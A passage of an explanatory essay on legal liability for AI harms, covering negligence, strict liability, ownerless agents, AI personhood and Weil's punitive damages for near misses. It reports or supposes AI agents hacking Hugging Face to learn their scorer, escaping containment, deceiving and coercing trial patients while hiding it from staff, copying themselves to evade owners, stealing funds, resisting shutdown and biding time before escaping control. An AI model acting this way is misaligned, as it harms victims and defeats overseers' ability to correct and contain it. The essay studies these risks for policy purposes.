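Neither repair removes the need to prove causation. Ramakrishnan points to *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), in which a patient received an overdose of a drug and later developed a fatal lung disease. The federal appeals court reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a court may find that the negligence caused it. A court could apply the same reasoning to a developer that skipped tests for deception and whose agent then deceived someone.

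In 2019, Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin warned that disputes about automated vehicles would be needlessly costly because they would turn into long arguments about software. Ramakrishnan thinks courts can judge an AI company by its tests, its release decisions and its models' accident rates without explaining the models' inner workings, just as they already judge careless drivers without understanding how their brains work.

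The same fixes could help Hugging Face, because breaking into another company's servers would be a crime if a person did it. Ramakrishnan suggests borrowing from the federal hacking law to define a developer's duty in such cases. Hugging Face could then sue for the cost of investigating the attack, and would need to prove that OpenAI was careless but not that anyone there intended the intrusion.

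### Is building advanced AI abnormally dangerous?

With these fixes, negligence comes close to strict liability for the worst behaviour. The main difference is that a developer who took reasonable care would still not be liable under negligence. Weil thinks such developers should be liable. He argues that nobody has solved the technical problem of making advanced AI safe, so a company can follow every accepted practice and still release something dangerous. He wants courts to apply strict liability to frontier AI, as they do to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger.

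American courts usually take their test for abnormally dangerous activities from the Restatements, summaries of the law that the American Law Institute writes for judges. The 1977 version lists six factors for a court to weigh together. Training a model and releasing it are separate activities, so a court could find one abnormally dangerous and not the other.

| Factor | Training and testing a frontier model | Releasing it |
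|---|---|---|
| High risk of harm to people or property | Disputed, and depends on the model and its access to the outside world | Disputed, and depends on what the model can do |
| Any harm likely to be great | Yes, if the model could attack infrastructure | Yes, if it could do that or help make a weapon |
| Reasonable care cannot remove the risk | Probably, because containment can fail | Probably, because users find ways around safeguards |
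| Activity is uncommon | Yes, for now | Less true as more companies release powerful models |
| Activity does not suit its location | Hard to apply, because an agent online can cause harm anywhere | Hard to apply for the same reason |
| Danger outweighs value to the community | Disputed | Disputed, and unlikely for a useful medical model |

The 2010 version is simpler and harder to satisfy. Strict liability applies only if the activity is not in common usage and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care.

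The requirement of physical harm excludes many of the cases that agents have produced so far. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) proposes strict liability for companies that host or use advanced models, but concedes that the doctrine traditionally covers injury and property damage, not financial loss or stolen data. He thinks courts might extend it, especially where a cyberattack leads to physical harm. An agent that shut down a hospital's ventilators would meet the requirement, but the customer who lost $5,000 to a sales agent would have no remedy under this kind of strict liability unless courts also changed the law on financial loss.

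The next question is how much risk remains after reasonable care. Porcaro argues that safeguards on advanced models will always be imperfect, and he calls the OpenAI attacks a perfect example. But OpenAI had switched off safeguards and missed warning signs, so the attacks are a better example of possible negligence and do not show what would have happened if it had been careful. An agent that escaped from a well-isolated, closely monitored test would be better evidence of the remaining risk.

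The words "everyone involved" therefore exclude most misuse, because a terrorist who uses a model to make a weapon is not taking care. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), Oregon's highest court refused to apply strict liability to a gun manufacturer because the danger came from improper use and not from the activity itself. An agent that causes harm on its own initiative is different because no human has to misuse it, and the law does not treat the agent as another person who failed to take care.

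The last obstacle to strict liability is common usage. Few companies can train a frontier model, but an activity can be common even if few companies do it. The Restatement's commentary gives the example of electricity, which one company may supply to a whole town. A court could treat an AI service that most people use every day the same way, though the comparison is weaker for an experimental model that only the developer's staff can use.

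The test therefore fits best when a developer trains or tests a powerful agent that nobody outside the company uses and that could cause physical harm by escaping, and worst when a criminal misuses a popular model that a developer has released. Product liability does not cover internal use, so strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities could fill part of that gap.

Ramakrishnan objects that courts would struggle to say which abilities are abnormally dangerous. An agent that can attack a power grid probably qualifies, but one that finds flaws in complicated software is harder to classify, because defenders need the same ability to repair their systems. A judge would have to weigh the risk of releasing it against the reasons for doing so, as judges already do in negligence cases.

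A legislature could avoid some of this difficulty by listing the activities it wants to cover. Porcaro thinks this would suit state legislatures, which could act without trying to keep up with AI research. But every list would need a boundary, which new models might soon make out of date.

### Can negligence reach the decision to build?

Weil has a more basic objection to negligence. If a driver in a large SUV hits someone, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, drunk or texting, but not whether they needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk. He expects courts to do the same with AI, examining a developer's safety tests without asking whether it should have trained or released the model at all.

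Ramakrishnan thinks this understates how much negligence can cover. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use, even with a warning. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball from a nearby ground, one of the judges said that if people cannot play cricket somewhere without creating a substantial risk, they should not play it there. On this reasoning, a developer that cannot make a dangerous model safe may be negligent for releasing it.

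He is right about the principle, but it would be harder to apply to frontier AI than to a drug. A drug company has trial results and a regulator's assessment of its product. A judge in an AI case would have less evidence, and might hesitate to let a jury condemn a technology that millions of people find useful. Courts sometimes decide questions with such broad consequences by ruling that no duty exists. Ramakrishnan doubts they would do so after a model had encouraged a child's suicide or stolen someone's property. Their rulings are harder to predict for a risk that nobody had seen before.

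For disasters that would bankrupt a developer, he adds a practical point to the economic argument for negligence. Under a negligence rule, the company's lawyers can tell managers that better testing might save the business in court.

Courts do not have to choose one rule for every harm. According to Ramakrishnan, Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, a leading advocate of product liability for AI, have more recently proposed negligence for some AI harms and product liability, strict liability or no liability for others. This approach makes sense because the strength of the arguments above depends on the activity. Uncaptured benefits are a strong reason to exempt a medical chatbot from strict liability but a weak reason to exempt a test of an agent's hacking ability. However, lawyers would then argue about which category a case belonged to, and a general-purpose agent may belong to several.

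### What is a reasonable AI?

Extending vicarious liability to AI agents would give the defrauded customer a claim without a new duty of care. It would work fairly well for conduct such as fraud, because a court can compare what the agent did with the legal definition.

In a 2024 essay, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, also of Yale, described AI systems as risky agents without intentions. They favour negligence because it is flexible enough for new problems and holds designers and users responsible for their own failures to take care. Ramakrishnan reaches a similar conclusion but thinks an agent that pursues goals has intentions in the sense that matters here, whether or not it is conscious. His proposed duty applies either way, because it depends only on how the law would treat a human who did the same thing.

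Carelessness is much harder to judge in an AI model than in a human employee. An employee is negligent if a reasonable person would have acted differently. An AI model may produce a diagnosis without any reasoning that a court can examine, and it can be worse than a child at one task even if it is better than every doctor at another.

One solution is to compare error rates. If careful doctors misdiagnose a disease in 5% of cases and a model does so in 8%, a court could call the model negligent. But if nearly all doctors start using that model, they will make its mistakes, their error rate will also approach 8%, and the model will seem reasonable. For a new task, such as running every appliance in a house, there may be no human group to compare the model with. A court could compare it with other AI systems instead, but would have to decide which models, tools and tasks were similar enough.

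Judging the model's behavior can also distract from what the developer did. Ramakrishnan imagines a user who asks whether a mushroom is safe to eat. If the model makes up a wrong answer, its behavior looks careless. If it copies the wrong answer from an unreliable database that the developer supplied, its behavior may have been reasonable given that data. The user gets just as sick either way, and the developer may have been more careless in the second case.

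*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) suggests using an AI system's observable traits as evidence about the people behind it. The system's pursuit of goals would stand in for intent, its predictions for foresight and its safety features for the standard of care. The paper then suggests mapping how developers, users and other AI systems contributed to the harm. This could help when one agent creates others and no human gave the instruction that caused the damage.

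Safety features are useful evidence, because people chose or neglected them. An agent's goals are much weaker evidence of what anyone intended. The OpenAI agents' goal of learning how their scorer worked does not show that anyone at OpenAI wanted them to break into Hugging Face.

### How liability can discourage disclosure

Ramakrishnan points out that a company that investigates the dangers of its model creates evidence that someone can use against it. An internal report might help a claimant prove causation, or show that managers knew of a risk and went ahead, which could lead to punitive damages. The company can cite the same report as proof of its care, but it may still decide that investigating less is safer. Neither of Ramakrishnan's repairs to liability would solve this problem.

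Makers of chemicals and cars face this temptation too, but regulators can require them to test their products and report dangers. The problem is worse in AI because there is less regulation and the companies that build frontier models hold much of the knowledge about them.

Liability can even favour publishing a model's weights, which is a riskier kind of release. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep records showing whether a hacker used it. If it publishes the weights instead, it can no longer stop misuse, but victims will also find it harder to prove that its model was involved. Under negligence, a jury might hold the decision to publish against the developer, which gives the developer some incentive to be careful. Strict liability does not add this incentive, because the developer's reasons for publishing do not affect whether it is liable.

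Supporters of strict liability can reply that it makes evidence of carelessness less important, so companies have less reason to avoid creating such evidence. Ramakrishnan thinks this would help only a little. Juries would still award more to a claimant who showed that a company had ignored a known danger, and evidence of causation would become more damaging because the claimant would no longer need to prove fault.

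The strong version of his malfunction rule should partly reduce the problem, because a developer that had to prove its own care would need records of its tests, and deliberate ignorance would be a poor defence. But the rule helps only after an identifiable model has harmed someone who sues. It gives a company little reason to disclose a danger publicly before it has hurt anyone, or to tell a victim whose attacker nobody has traced.

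For these reasons, and because liability cannot fully deter a harm larger than a company's assets, Ramakrishnan concludes that AI needs to be regulated before harm occurs. He wants government bodies or neutral outside experts to have the power to ensure that developers investigate and reduce risks. If the law requires every developer to run a test and report the result, a company cannot protect itself by choosing not to look for risks. He would keep tort law as a backstop, because regulators may lack expertise or come under the influence of the companies they oversee.

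## An AI agent with no owner

Negligence and strict liability claims both need a defendant. California could sue over the Hugging Face attack because the agents belonged to OpenAI. In *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, Lopez (2026) asks what would happen if an agent had no owner. He runs the AI Rights Institute, which proposes legal and economic rules for AI accountability.

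Lopez's hypothetical agent, Lucy, starts out in a developer's lab or on a teenager's laptop, with web access, an email account and a cryptocurrency wallet. Lucy then creates a second wallet that only it controls and copies itself to a rented server, and nobody can work out where it came from. Lopez acknowledges that no such case has been documented, but he thinks current technology would allow one.

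*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) describes three ways an agent could become untraceable. Someone could lose track of an agent that carries no identifying information. An agent could create another agent that has no recorded link to it. Or someone could build an untraceable agent on purpose, to avoid taxes and liability. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) warns that an owner could also die while the agent went on earning enough to pay for its server.

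### Whom could a victim sue?

Suppose Lucy, an AI agent with no owner, pays its server bills by keeping the books of small businesses. One day it moves $40,000 from a baker's account into its own wallet.

The company that developed the underlying model may be the easiest defendant to find, because only a few companies can afford to train such models. But if it published the weights, anyone could have altered them, and the baker has no access to Lucy's code to check whether anyone did. The baker also lost only money, so under current American negligence law the developer probably owed no duty to prevent the loss. Even if courts created such a duty, the baker would have to show that the theft was caused by a flaw in the model rather than by instructions from the unknown person who set Lucy up.

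*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) adds that developers may escape responsibility because they cannot predict what an agent will do. That overstates their protection. Developers know that agents sometimes deceive people, so this kind of harm is foreseeable. Lack of evidence is a bigger problem for the baker than foreseeability.

Whoever launched Lucy is a better defendant, because they gave an agent money and left it unsupervised. In California, AB 316 would stop them from arguing that Lucy acted on its own. But the baker doesn't know who they are. If they have died, their heirs may have divided the estate years ago. If the thief is a copy of a copy, whoever launched the original could also argue that it was a different agent with a different purpose.

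The baker might be able to trace the server to a hosting company. According to Fagan, a host is generally liable only if it knowingly helps with illegal activity, and a malicious agent could disguise itself as an ordinary customer. After a complaint, the host would know enough to shut the server down and would take a legal risk by refusing. A shutdown would not recover the $40,000, and it might not prevent the next theft, because Lucy might have another copy elsewhere.

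There may be no payment provider to sue, because whoever holds the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet controls the money without a bank. If Lucy used an exchange to convert the cryptocurrency to dollars, the exchange might be able to freeze the funds. But American courts seldom find that a financial firm owed a duty to a stranger whom its customer cheated.

The only person the baker can name might be someone Lucy hired. Krook notes that agents can already pay people to run errands through online platforms. A courier who collected a bank card for Lucy without knowing about the theft would lack criminal intent. Krook suggests making such workers strictly liable under criminal law for risks that are common knowledge, but this could punish the person who knew least about the scheme because nobody else could be prosecuted.

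### Registers and identity systems

One remedy is to record who owns each agent. On 10 November 2026, the Linux Foundation launched the Agent Name Service, a project meant to help people find out who is behind an agent, as domain names and security certificates do for websites. It could help a victim trace an honest company's agent, but someone who wanted to hide an agent would not register it.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, would eventually make registration compulsory for agents that deal with the public. They would also require businesses to check an agent's registration, as banks must check their customers' identities. An agent renting a server would present a digital credential, and the host would check it against a public register in a fraction of a second. The register would link the agent to a human owner and could limit what the agent was allowed to do,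 for example by barring it from deals above $10,000.

Arbel and colleagues think the market would not achieve this by itself. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never had a chance to check its credentials, and some businesses would rather not know who their customers are. One penalty they suggest is joint liability for businesses that fail to check.

Joint liability could help the baker more than the register itself. A host that rented Lucy a server without checking would be easy to find and probably able to pay $40,000. It would no longer matter that the host didn't know about the theft.

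*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a registration system that would exclude agents with unclear ownership. A registered agent would lose its authority when its credential expired or it failed to check in on time, and every participating system would then refuse to deal with it. An agent whose owner died after registration would therefore soon be unable to deal with those systems.

A register would be less effective against deliberate evasion. Lucy could run on a private computer, use stolen credentials or rent a server in a country that ignores the rules. Leibo and colleagues doubt that requiring a human sponsor would be enough, partly because owners can hide behind anonymous companies. Banks have the same problem with money launderers, and their checks make hiding harder but don't prevent it.

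Fagan would use property law to deal with agents already operating outside anyone's control. Whoever first gained control of an untraceable agent would own it, as hunters have traditionally owned the wild animals they catch. If an agent wasn't worth the effort of capturing, a government or charity could offer a bounty. The new owner would pay tax on the agent's earnings and be responsible for what it did from then on.

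Legislators would have to change hacking laws to allow such captures. They would also have to decide who owes the baker $40,000. If whoever caught the agent took on its debt, fewer people would try to catch it. Otherwise, the baker could recover only what was left in the wallet.

### Making the agent a legal person

A more radical remedy is to let victims sue the agent. Only a legal person can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Companies are legal persons, but AI systems are not.

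Leibo and colleagues find a precedent in maritime law. When a ship's owner is abroad or hidden behind other companies, a claimant can sue the ship, and the court can seize and sell it to pay the claim. They suggest that courts could similarly seize an agent's funds or its registered right to do business. But a ship is valuable and can be in only one port at a time, while Lucy's software might be worth little to a buyer and could be running in several places. The money in its wallet might be all there was to seize, and the court would need the wallet's key to take it.

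In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider eventually making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for repairing any damage they caused. The next year, more than 150 experts in robotics, law and other fields signed an open letter against the idea. They said that Parliament had overestimated what robots could do, and that robots were unlike companies, which have people who represent and direct them. In 2020, Parliament dropped the idea and stated that AI systems have no legal personality.

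The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, reopened the question in a discussion paper in July 2025. It warned that autonomous AI might cause harm for which no person would be liable. It raised legal personality for AI as a possible but radical answer and did not recommend it.

Politicians disagree about whether AI agents should have legal standing of their own. Pearson's *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* reports that Argentina's President Milei has proposed letting AI agents own and manage corporations and bear responsibility for them. Hoel and Aguirre's *The Rights Monster* (2026) reports that Delaware is exploring a type of company run entirely by an AI agent, while at least four US states forbid AI personhood. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* quotes the sponsor of Idaho's ban as saying that one of its aims was to protect "individual accountability".

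Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein made a different case for AI rights in 2024, based on human safety. Using game theory, they argued that humans and powerful AI systems with conflicting goals may each do best by attacking first, because neither can trust the other to hold back. If AI systems could own property, make contracts and sue, both sides could gain more by continuing to trade than by attacking. Courts could also punish an AI system by taking its property.

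### Can damages deter an AI system?

Damages can deter an AI system only if it owns something, values it and expects to lose it for breaking the law. Lucy already controls money in practice, and legislators could make Lucy the legal owner of that money.

Arbel and colleagues argue that an agent can value money without being conscious or feeling fear. An agent pursuing almost any goal needs computing power, which costs money, so a fine makes the goal harder to reach. In a simulation they built, language models changed their behaviour when the legal penalties changed. This suggests that models can take a stated penalty into account, but it doesn't show that they would expect a real court to impose one. Money also matters less to an agent that can finish its task before a court rules.

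It is also unclear whose losses an agent would count as its own. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, one of whom always gets the blame for what the other does. If the guilty twin doesn't care about her sister, punishing the sister deters nobody. If each is content as long as one of them prospers, a court has to punish both to deter either. Copies of an AI model raise the same problem, and models may differ in how much they care about their copies. When Palisade Research told models that they were running on the only copy and would never run again, those that already resisted being shut down resisted more.

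An agent that can hide is even less likely to expect a loss. Suppose Lucy cares only about money, and had $20,000 before the theft and $60,000 after it. The table shows how much Lucy would keep, and how likely a court would have to be to catch it before it would expect to lose money by stealing.

| What the court can take | Lucy keeps if not caught | Lucy keeps if caught | Chance of being caught needed to deter the theft |
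|---|---|---|---|
| The baker's loss of $40,000 | $60,000 | $20,000 | Even certainty only makes Lucy indifferent |
| Everything Lucy owns | $60,000 | $0 | More than two-thirds |
| Whatever is left after Lucy moves $50,000 to a hidden copy that it cares about equally | $60,000 | $50,000 | No chance is high enough |

A court could add to the penalty by cancelling Lucy's registration, which would cost it future earnings. But Leibo and colleagues note that a punished agent might clone itself and obtain new credentials, much as dishonest directors close an indebted company and open another. The AI Rights Institute's *What We Believe and What We Don't Believe* adds reputation as a restraint, because a bad record makes it harder to get insurance or a loan. But an agent that can change its name can also escape its bad record.

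Fagan doubts that legal personhood would solve the problem, because an agent that owned property could hide it using untraceable copies of itself. Damages are more likely to deter a registered agent that runs a lasting business and keeps its money where a court can take it. But such an agent would usually have an owner the victim could sue anyway.

### A shield for companies

Critics worry that companies would use AI personhood to avoid paying for harm. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too* compares this to setting up a foreign subsidiary. A delivery company could make its dispatching agent a separate legal person with $10,000 in the bank and keep the profits. If the agent caused a $1 million crash, the victims could take the $10,000 but might get nothing from the company.

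Some supporters of AI legal personhood want to move liability away from companies. In *AI Legal Personhood*, Lopez proposes making AI systems directly liable for their autonomous choices. He says this would solve several problems, including companies' unlimited liability for those choices. Hoel and Aguirre would instead require human control of every AI system, along with registration and decisions that people can read in court.

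Arbel and colleagues reply that an agent's liability can be added to its owner's. If a shop worker attacks a customer, the worker is liable, and the employer may be too if it hired or supervised the worker carelessly. They propose an "algorithmic corporation", which AI systems would run but identifiable humans would own. The owners would risk losing their investment, and anyone who had negligently created a harmful system would still be liable. Courts could also hold owners personally liable if the owners had underfunded the corporation or used it to hide fraud.

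However, Arbel and colleagues would normally limit owners' liability to the amount they had invested, partly to encourage people to use these corporations. American courts seldom make owners pay more just because a company was short of money, so the delivery company might still avoid paying most of the damages. Arbel and colleagues accept that legislators might have to remove the limit if owners turned out to be paying too little.

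Leibo and colleagues suggest requiring agents to have registered capital or insurance. They compare this to a practice in ancient Rome, where slave owners could give a slave a separate fund for doing business and were liable only up to the amount in the fund. A similar fund would protect the delivery company's victims only if it held close to $1 million, because otherwise the agent would be judgment-proof.

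According to *The Phantom Agent*, courts can already attribute an AI system's conduct to identifiable people without making the system a legal person. That would work for the delivery company but not for Lucy, because nobody can identify a person behind Lucy. Legislators could limit personhood to agents whose owners nobody can find, so that a known company could not use an agent's personhood to avoid liability. This would give dishonest companies a reason to hide their ownership of agents, so the law would also need heavy penalties for doing so.

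## Punitive damages for near misses

Knowing whom to sue is not enough if the harm is too large for anyone to pay for or leaves nobody alive to sue. Weil proposes that when a company's AI causes a smaller harm that shows a catastrophe was possible, courts would make the company pay for having risked the catastrophe as well as for the harm it did. He first circulated the idea in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The current version, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, is due to appear in the *Oregon Law Review* in 2027.

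Weil's main example is an AI system that recruits patients for a trial of a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people and hides this from the staff. Some patients fall seriously ill and sue. The companies responsible can afford to compensate them. But when the companies deployed a system that would deceive people, they could not have been confident that the damage would stop at one drug trial. Weil would award the patients punitive damages for the larger disaster the companies risked, on top of compensation for their injuries.

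Punitive damages for near misses could greatly change what a company will spend on safety. The $50 billion company in the earlier example runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing a $1 trillion harm. It refused a $200 million precaution because its own expected loss was only $50 million. Suppose its system also has a 1 in 20 chance of causing a near miss, which would lead to a $20 billion award. The company now expects to pay $1 billion, which equals the expected harm to society, so the precaution is worth buying if it removes the danger.

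Shavell's multiplier increases damages for harm the claimant has already suffered when wrongdoers often escape liability. Weil would extend this to harm that has not happened to anybody.

### The formula

In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024), Weil gives a formula for the punitive damages *S* that one claimant should receive:

*S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)*

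| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *N* | Expected harm from catastrophes for which nobody could collect damages |
| *CP* | This claimant's compensatory damages |
| *CT* | Total payable harm that the company should have expected |
| *EP* | How far precautions against this claimant's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk |
| *EA* | The average of that figure across all the payable harms |

*EP* and *EA* are elasticities, which are ratios of one percentage change to another. If precautions that halve the claimant's expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, *EP* is 1. If they cut the catastrophic risk by only 10%, *EP* is 0.2.

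Suppose *N* is $10 million and a medical AI is certain to cost two patients $100,000 each. It lies to one patient to get her into a clinical trial and gives the other the wrong dose because its drug database is out of date. Preventing the lies would reduce the catastrophic risk proportionally, so *EP* is 1 for the first patient. Correcting the database would not reduce that risk at all, so *EP* is 0 for the second. The average *EP* is 0.5. The first patient receives $10 million in punitive damages and the second receives none.

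If the developer corrects only the database, it saves $100,000 in compensation but still owes the first patient $10 million. It has to make the model less dangerous to reduce the punitive damages.

The punitive award depends heavily on how a court measures *CT*. Weil defines it as expected harm, but then says that estimating it means working out how much harm the system has actually done. The two are equal only if the harm was certain to happen. His worked example in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) has 100 trial patients who each suffer $100,000 of harm, and a 0.2% risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $2 billion, so each patient receives $20 million in punitive damages.

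If the drug trial had only a 1 in 100 chance of going wrong in this way, the companies would have expected to pay $20 million for creating a $2 billion risk. For them to expect to pay the full $2 billion, the total award would have to be $200 billion. The formula gives that result if *CT* means expected harm. That reading also fits Weil's stated goal of having companies expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

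### Compulsory insurance

The threat of a large award has little effect on a developer that believes its models are safe or that near misses will be rare. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* therefore also proposes requiring liability insurance to train or deploy an advanced system, with minimum coverage that rises with the system's dangerous capabilities. Regulators would base the minimum on anticipated capabilities before training and on measured capabilities before deployment. A developer that could not get an affordable policy would have to wait or make its system safer, unless its investors put up enough capital to cover the risk.

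Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, proposes insurance policies that would run for a year and cover the developer's whole business. A new frontier training run or a decision to publish a model's weights would trigger a fresh assessment. Insurers would charge more for systems that are hard to evaluate, giving developers a financial reason to be more open about them.

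Weil also accepts that premiums would not reflect the most extreme risks, because a catastrophe would bankrupt the insurer too. In a 2024 AXRP interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he said existing policies tend to have a limit of around $10 billion. The host, Daniel Filan, calculated that this would cover roughly 1,000 deaths at the value US regulators put on a life. In Weil's scheme, ordinary damages and insurance deal with harms below the limit, and near-miss awards deal with the risk of larger ones. A developer that proved it could buy $100 billion of coverage would have its limit raised to match.

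If insurers also had to pay near-miss awards, they would raise premiums to cover them, and developers would pay for catastrophic risk before anything went wrong. But California and several other states prohibit insurance for punitive damages, so legislators would have to make an exception.

### The price of extinction

Regulators value a life at about $10 million, so the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, not counting future generations. The table shows the award needed if a related, payable incident has a 1 in 100 chance of happening, so each award is 100 times the expected loss.

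| Risk of extinction | Expected loss | Award needed | Could an AI company pay it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | $80 billion | $8 trillion | No |
| 1 in 10 million | $8 billion | $800 billion | Only the very richest, if any |
| 1 in 100 million | $800 million | $80 billion | Some of the largest |
| 1 in a billion | $80 million | $8 billion | Yes, if it is large |

Near-miss damages can therefore charge a company in full for a risk of extinction only if that risk is very small. A company that could pay $1 trillion, the highest insurable loss assumed in Weil's paper, would reach its limit at a risk of about 1 in 8 million. Filan said in the interview that many people who study the subject put the risk from AI as a whole above 10%, although the risk from any single system would be lower.

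Weil expresses the same limit as a ratio. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. If there are only 10, he doubts that the awards would give companies enough reason to reduce the most extreme risks. If the largest insurable loss is $1 trillion, covering extinction, valued at $80 quadrillion, would take about 80,000 expected near misses per extinction.

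Near-miss damages can greatly increase a company's expected loss even when they are too small to match the expected harm. Without them, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction represents an expected financial loss of at most $1 million to a company worth $1 trillion. With them, the company also faces a 1 in 100 chance of losing everything, an expected loss of $10 billion. This is only an eighth of the $80 billion expected harm, but 10,000 times the expected loss without near-miss damages.

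However, the award gives such a company no reason to make extinction slightly less likely. If the company halved the risk, the award would fall from $8 trillion to $4 trillion, which would still bankrupt it. The company could reduce its expected loss only by making the near miss itself less likely or by cutting the risk of extinction to less than an eighth of its original level.

American law on fatal accidents creates a further problem because relatives can sue for what they lost through a death, but almost no state awards damages for the value of the life to the person who died. Weil points out that, taken literally, this would put the damages for a quick and painless extinction at zero, because no relatives would be left to suffer a loss. He doubts that a court that accepted the rest of his argument would apply the rule so literally, but he would like legislators to change it.

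### Who sets the probabilities?

A jury would have to decide whether the risk was one in a million or one in a billion, and the award would be a thousand times larger in the first case. Weil suggests breaking the question down by having evaluators estimate, for each way a system might cause a catastrophe, whether the system was capable of it and how likely it would be to do it if it could. Adding up the expected harms would give only a minimum figure for *N*, since nobody can list every possible disaster.

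The jury would use the risk estimate that a reasonable person would have made when the company trained or deployed the system, given what the company knew or should have known. Evaluators can use the near miss to decide which dangers to examine, but they should not raise their estimates just because it happened.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, predicts that courts' estimates would be improvised and vary widely. He doubts that such an unpredictable threat would make developers more careful, and suggests that some might consider lawyers a safer investment than safety research.

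Weil has two replies. In the AXRP interview, he said juries do not need to be precise because what matters is the amount companies expect to pay, and errors in both directions will cancel out as long as juries are not systematically biased. In his reply to critics of liability, he argued that regulators also have to estimate these risks to decide which precautions are worth their cost, and that they must do so earlier, before a system's failure has provided evidence of its dangers.

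Errors in jury awards cancel out only if the company can pay the awards that are too high. Suppose the right award is $600 billion, but half of juries award $1.2 trillion and the other half award nothing. The average award is correct, yet a company worth $600 billion would pay only $300 billion on average.

The comparison with regulators is also too favourable to juries. A jury using Weil's formula has to choose a probability for the risk, whereas a regulator can require developers to isolate their hacking tests from the internet without knowing whether the risk is one in a million or one in a hundred million, because the precaution is worthwhile in either case.

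A fixed rule would leave juries less to decide. The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed punitive damages that would increase with the number of items an incident matched on a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone. Weil finds the formula arbitrary because it weights every item equally and many of them are matters of degree. He would be happy for legislators to adopt a simpler formula than his own if it tracked the risk well, but he does not think researchers have found one.

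The formula could also discourage developers from testing for dangers, because a high estimate of the risk would raise the award. Counting what the developer should have known, as well as what it knew, removes some of the advantage of not testing. But a claimant would struggle to prove what a test would have shown if nobody ran it.

### Would a near miss come first?

Punitive damages for near misses depend on near misses being much more common than catastrophes. Weil replies that few near misses need to actually happen. If the law is clear in advance, companies will take care because they expect to be sued, and in theory they might never have to pay. The approach only requires a high probability that a dangerous system would cause harm the company could pay for before it caused a catastrophe.

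The Hugging Face attack is evidence that near misses happen. Suppose Hugging Face proved $2 million in losses, and a jury found that OpenAI's test had carried a 1 in 100,000 risk of an uninsurable $1 trillion attack on infrastructure. The expected loss from that risk is $10 million. If an intrusion like this one had a 1 in 10 chance of happening, the punitive damages would be $10 million divided by 1/10, or $100 million.

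But a claimant must win an ordinary claim before receiving punitive damages, and a court might throw out a negligence claim by Hugging Face because the company lost only money. Many near misses have no victim. Each of the more than 80 losses of control that California alleges at OpenAI might have revealed a serious danger, but if the agents harmed nobody outside the company, nobody could sue.

If AI advanced suddenly, a catastrophe could happen before the first case reached a verdict. Courts cannot announce a rule until someone brings a case, so Weil prefers that legislators set out the liability in a statute.

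### Hiding the symptoms

In the AXRP interview, Weil described several ways a developer could respond if it found during testing that its model deceives people. The cheapest is to train the model not to show the specific behaviour the test revealed, which almost certainly would not solve the underlying problem. The most expensive is to wait until researchers understand such systems better. He wants near-miss damages to help the people inside AI companies who argue for waiting, so that their employers become "as cautious as I would be if I owned the world".

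Companies may prevent the incidents that get them sued without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil accepts that this is a problem, and his formula is meant to deal with it. In the earlier example of a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction, the expected loss is $80 million and the award is $8 billion. If the developer halves the chance of a near miss from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 but leaves the risk of extinction unchanged, the award doubles to $16 billion. The developer's expected punitive damages therefore remain $80 million.

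This works only if three things are true:

- The jury has to know how unlikely the near miss was and base *CT* on expected harm. If it uses the actual harm, the award is $80 million in both cases, and halving the chance of a near miss halves the expected payment.
- The company has to be able to pay the larger award. At a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, the company worth $1 trillion would cut its expected loss from $10 billion to $5 billion by halving the chance of a near miss, although extinction would be just as likely.
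- Some payable harm has to remain possible. As Weil acknowledges, a developer that eliminated it completely would owe no punitive damages, whatever other risks it was running.

The same precaution will often prevent both kinds of harm. Weil's examples are better security against model theft, stronger containment and closer monitoring of agents. He argues that weakened safeguards and broken containment, the failures behind the Hugging Face breach, would also cause the worst disasters. His argument is convincing for agents that escape, but less so for a model that has learned which behaviour gets it retrained.

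### An AI that waits

The system in the drug trial gave itself away for a minor goal. A more capable one might serve its users faithfully until it had an opportunity to escape human control, and no one would have grounds to sue before then.

Weil offers several reasons to expect warnings anyway. Some systems will care only about their immediate task and will not mind being caught once they have finished it. Others may try to seize power and fail, perhaps after defrauding people online to gain resources. An AI may also act before it is ready, because its developers might change its goals if it waits. Even if one system gives no warning, a similar one might, which would give developers a reason to guard against the problem.

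These are reasons to think that some dangerous systems will reveal themselves, but one that does not could still cause a catastrophe. An award against one developer may warn its competitors, but it does not make them pay for the risks their own models pose. Insurance does not solve this problem, because an insurer that expects no near misses has no reason to raise the premium. Weil concedes that liability would protect too little against such dangers and that other policies would be needed. He has mentioned requiring government approval of new models, like that for medicines, as a possible backstop.

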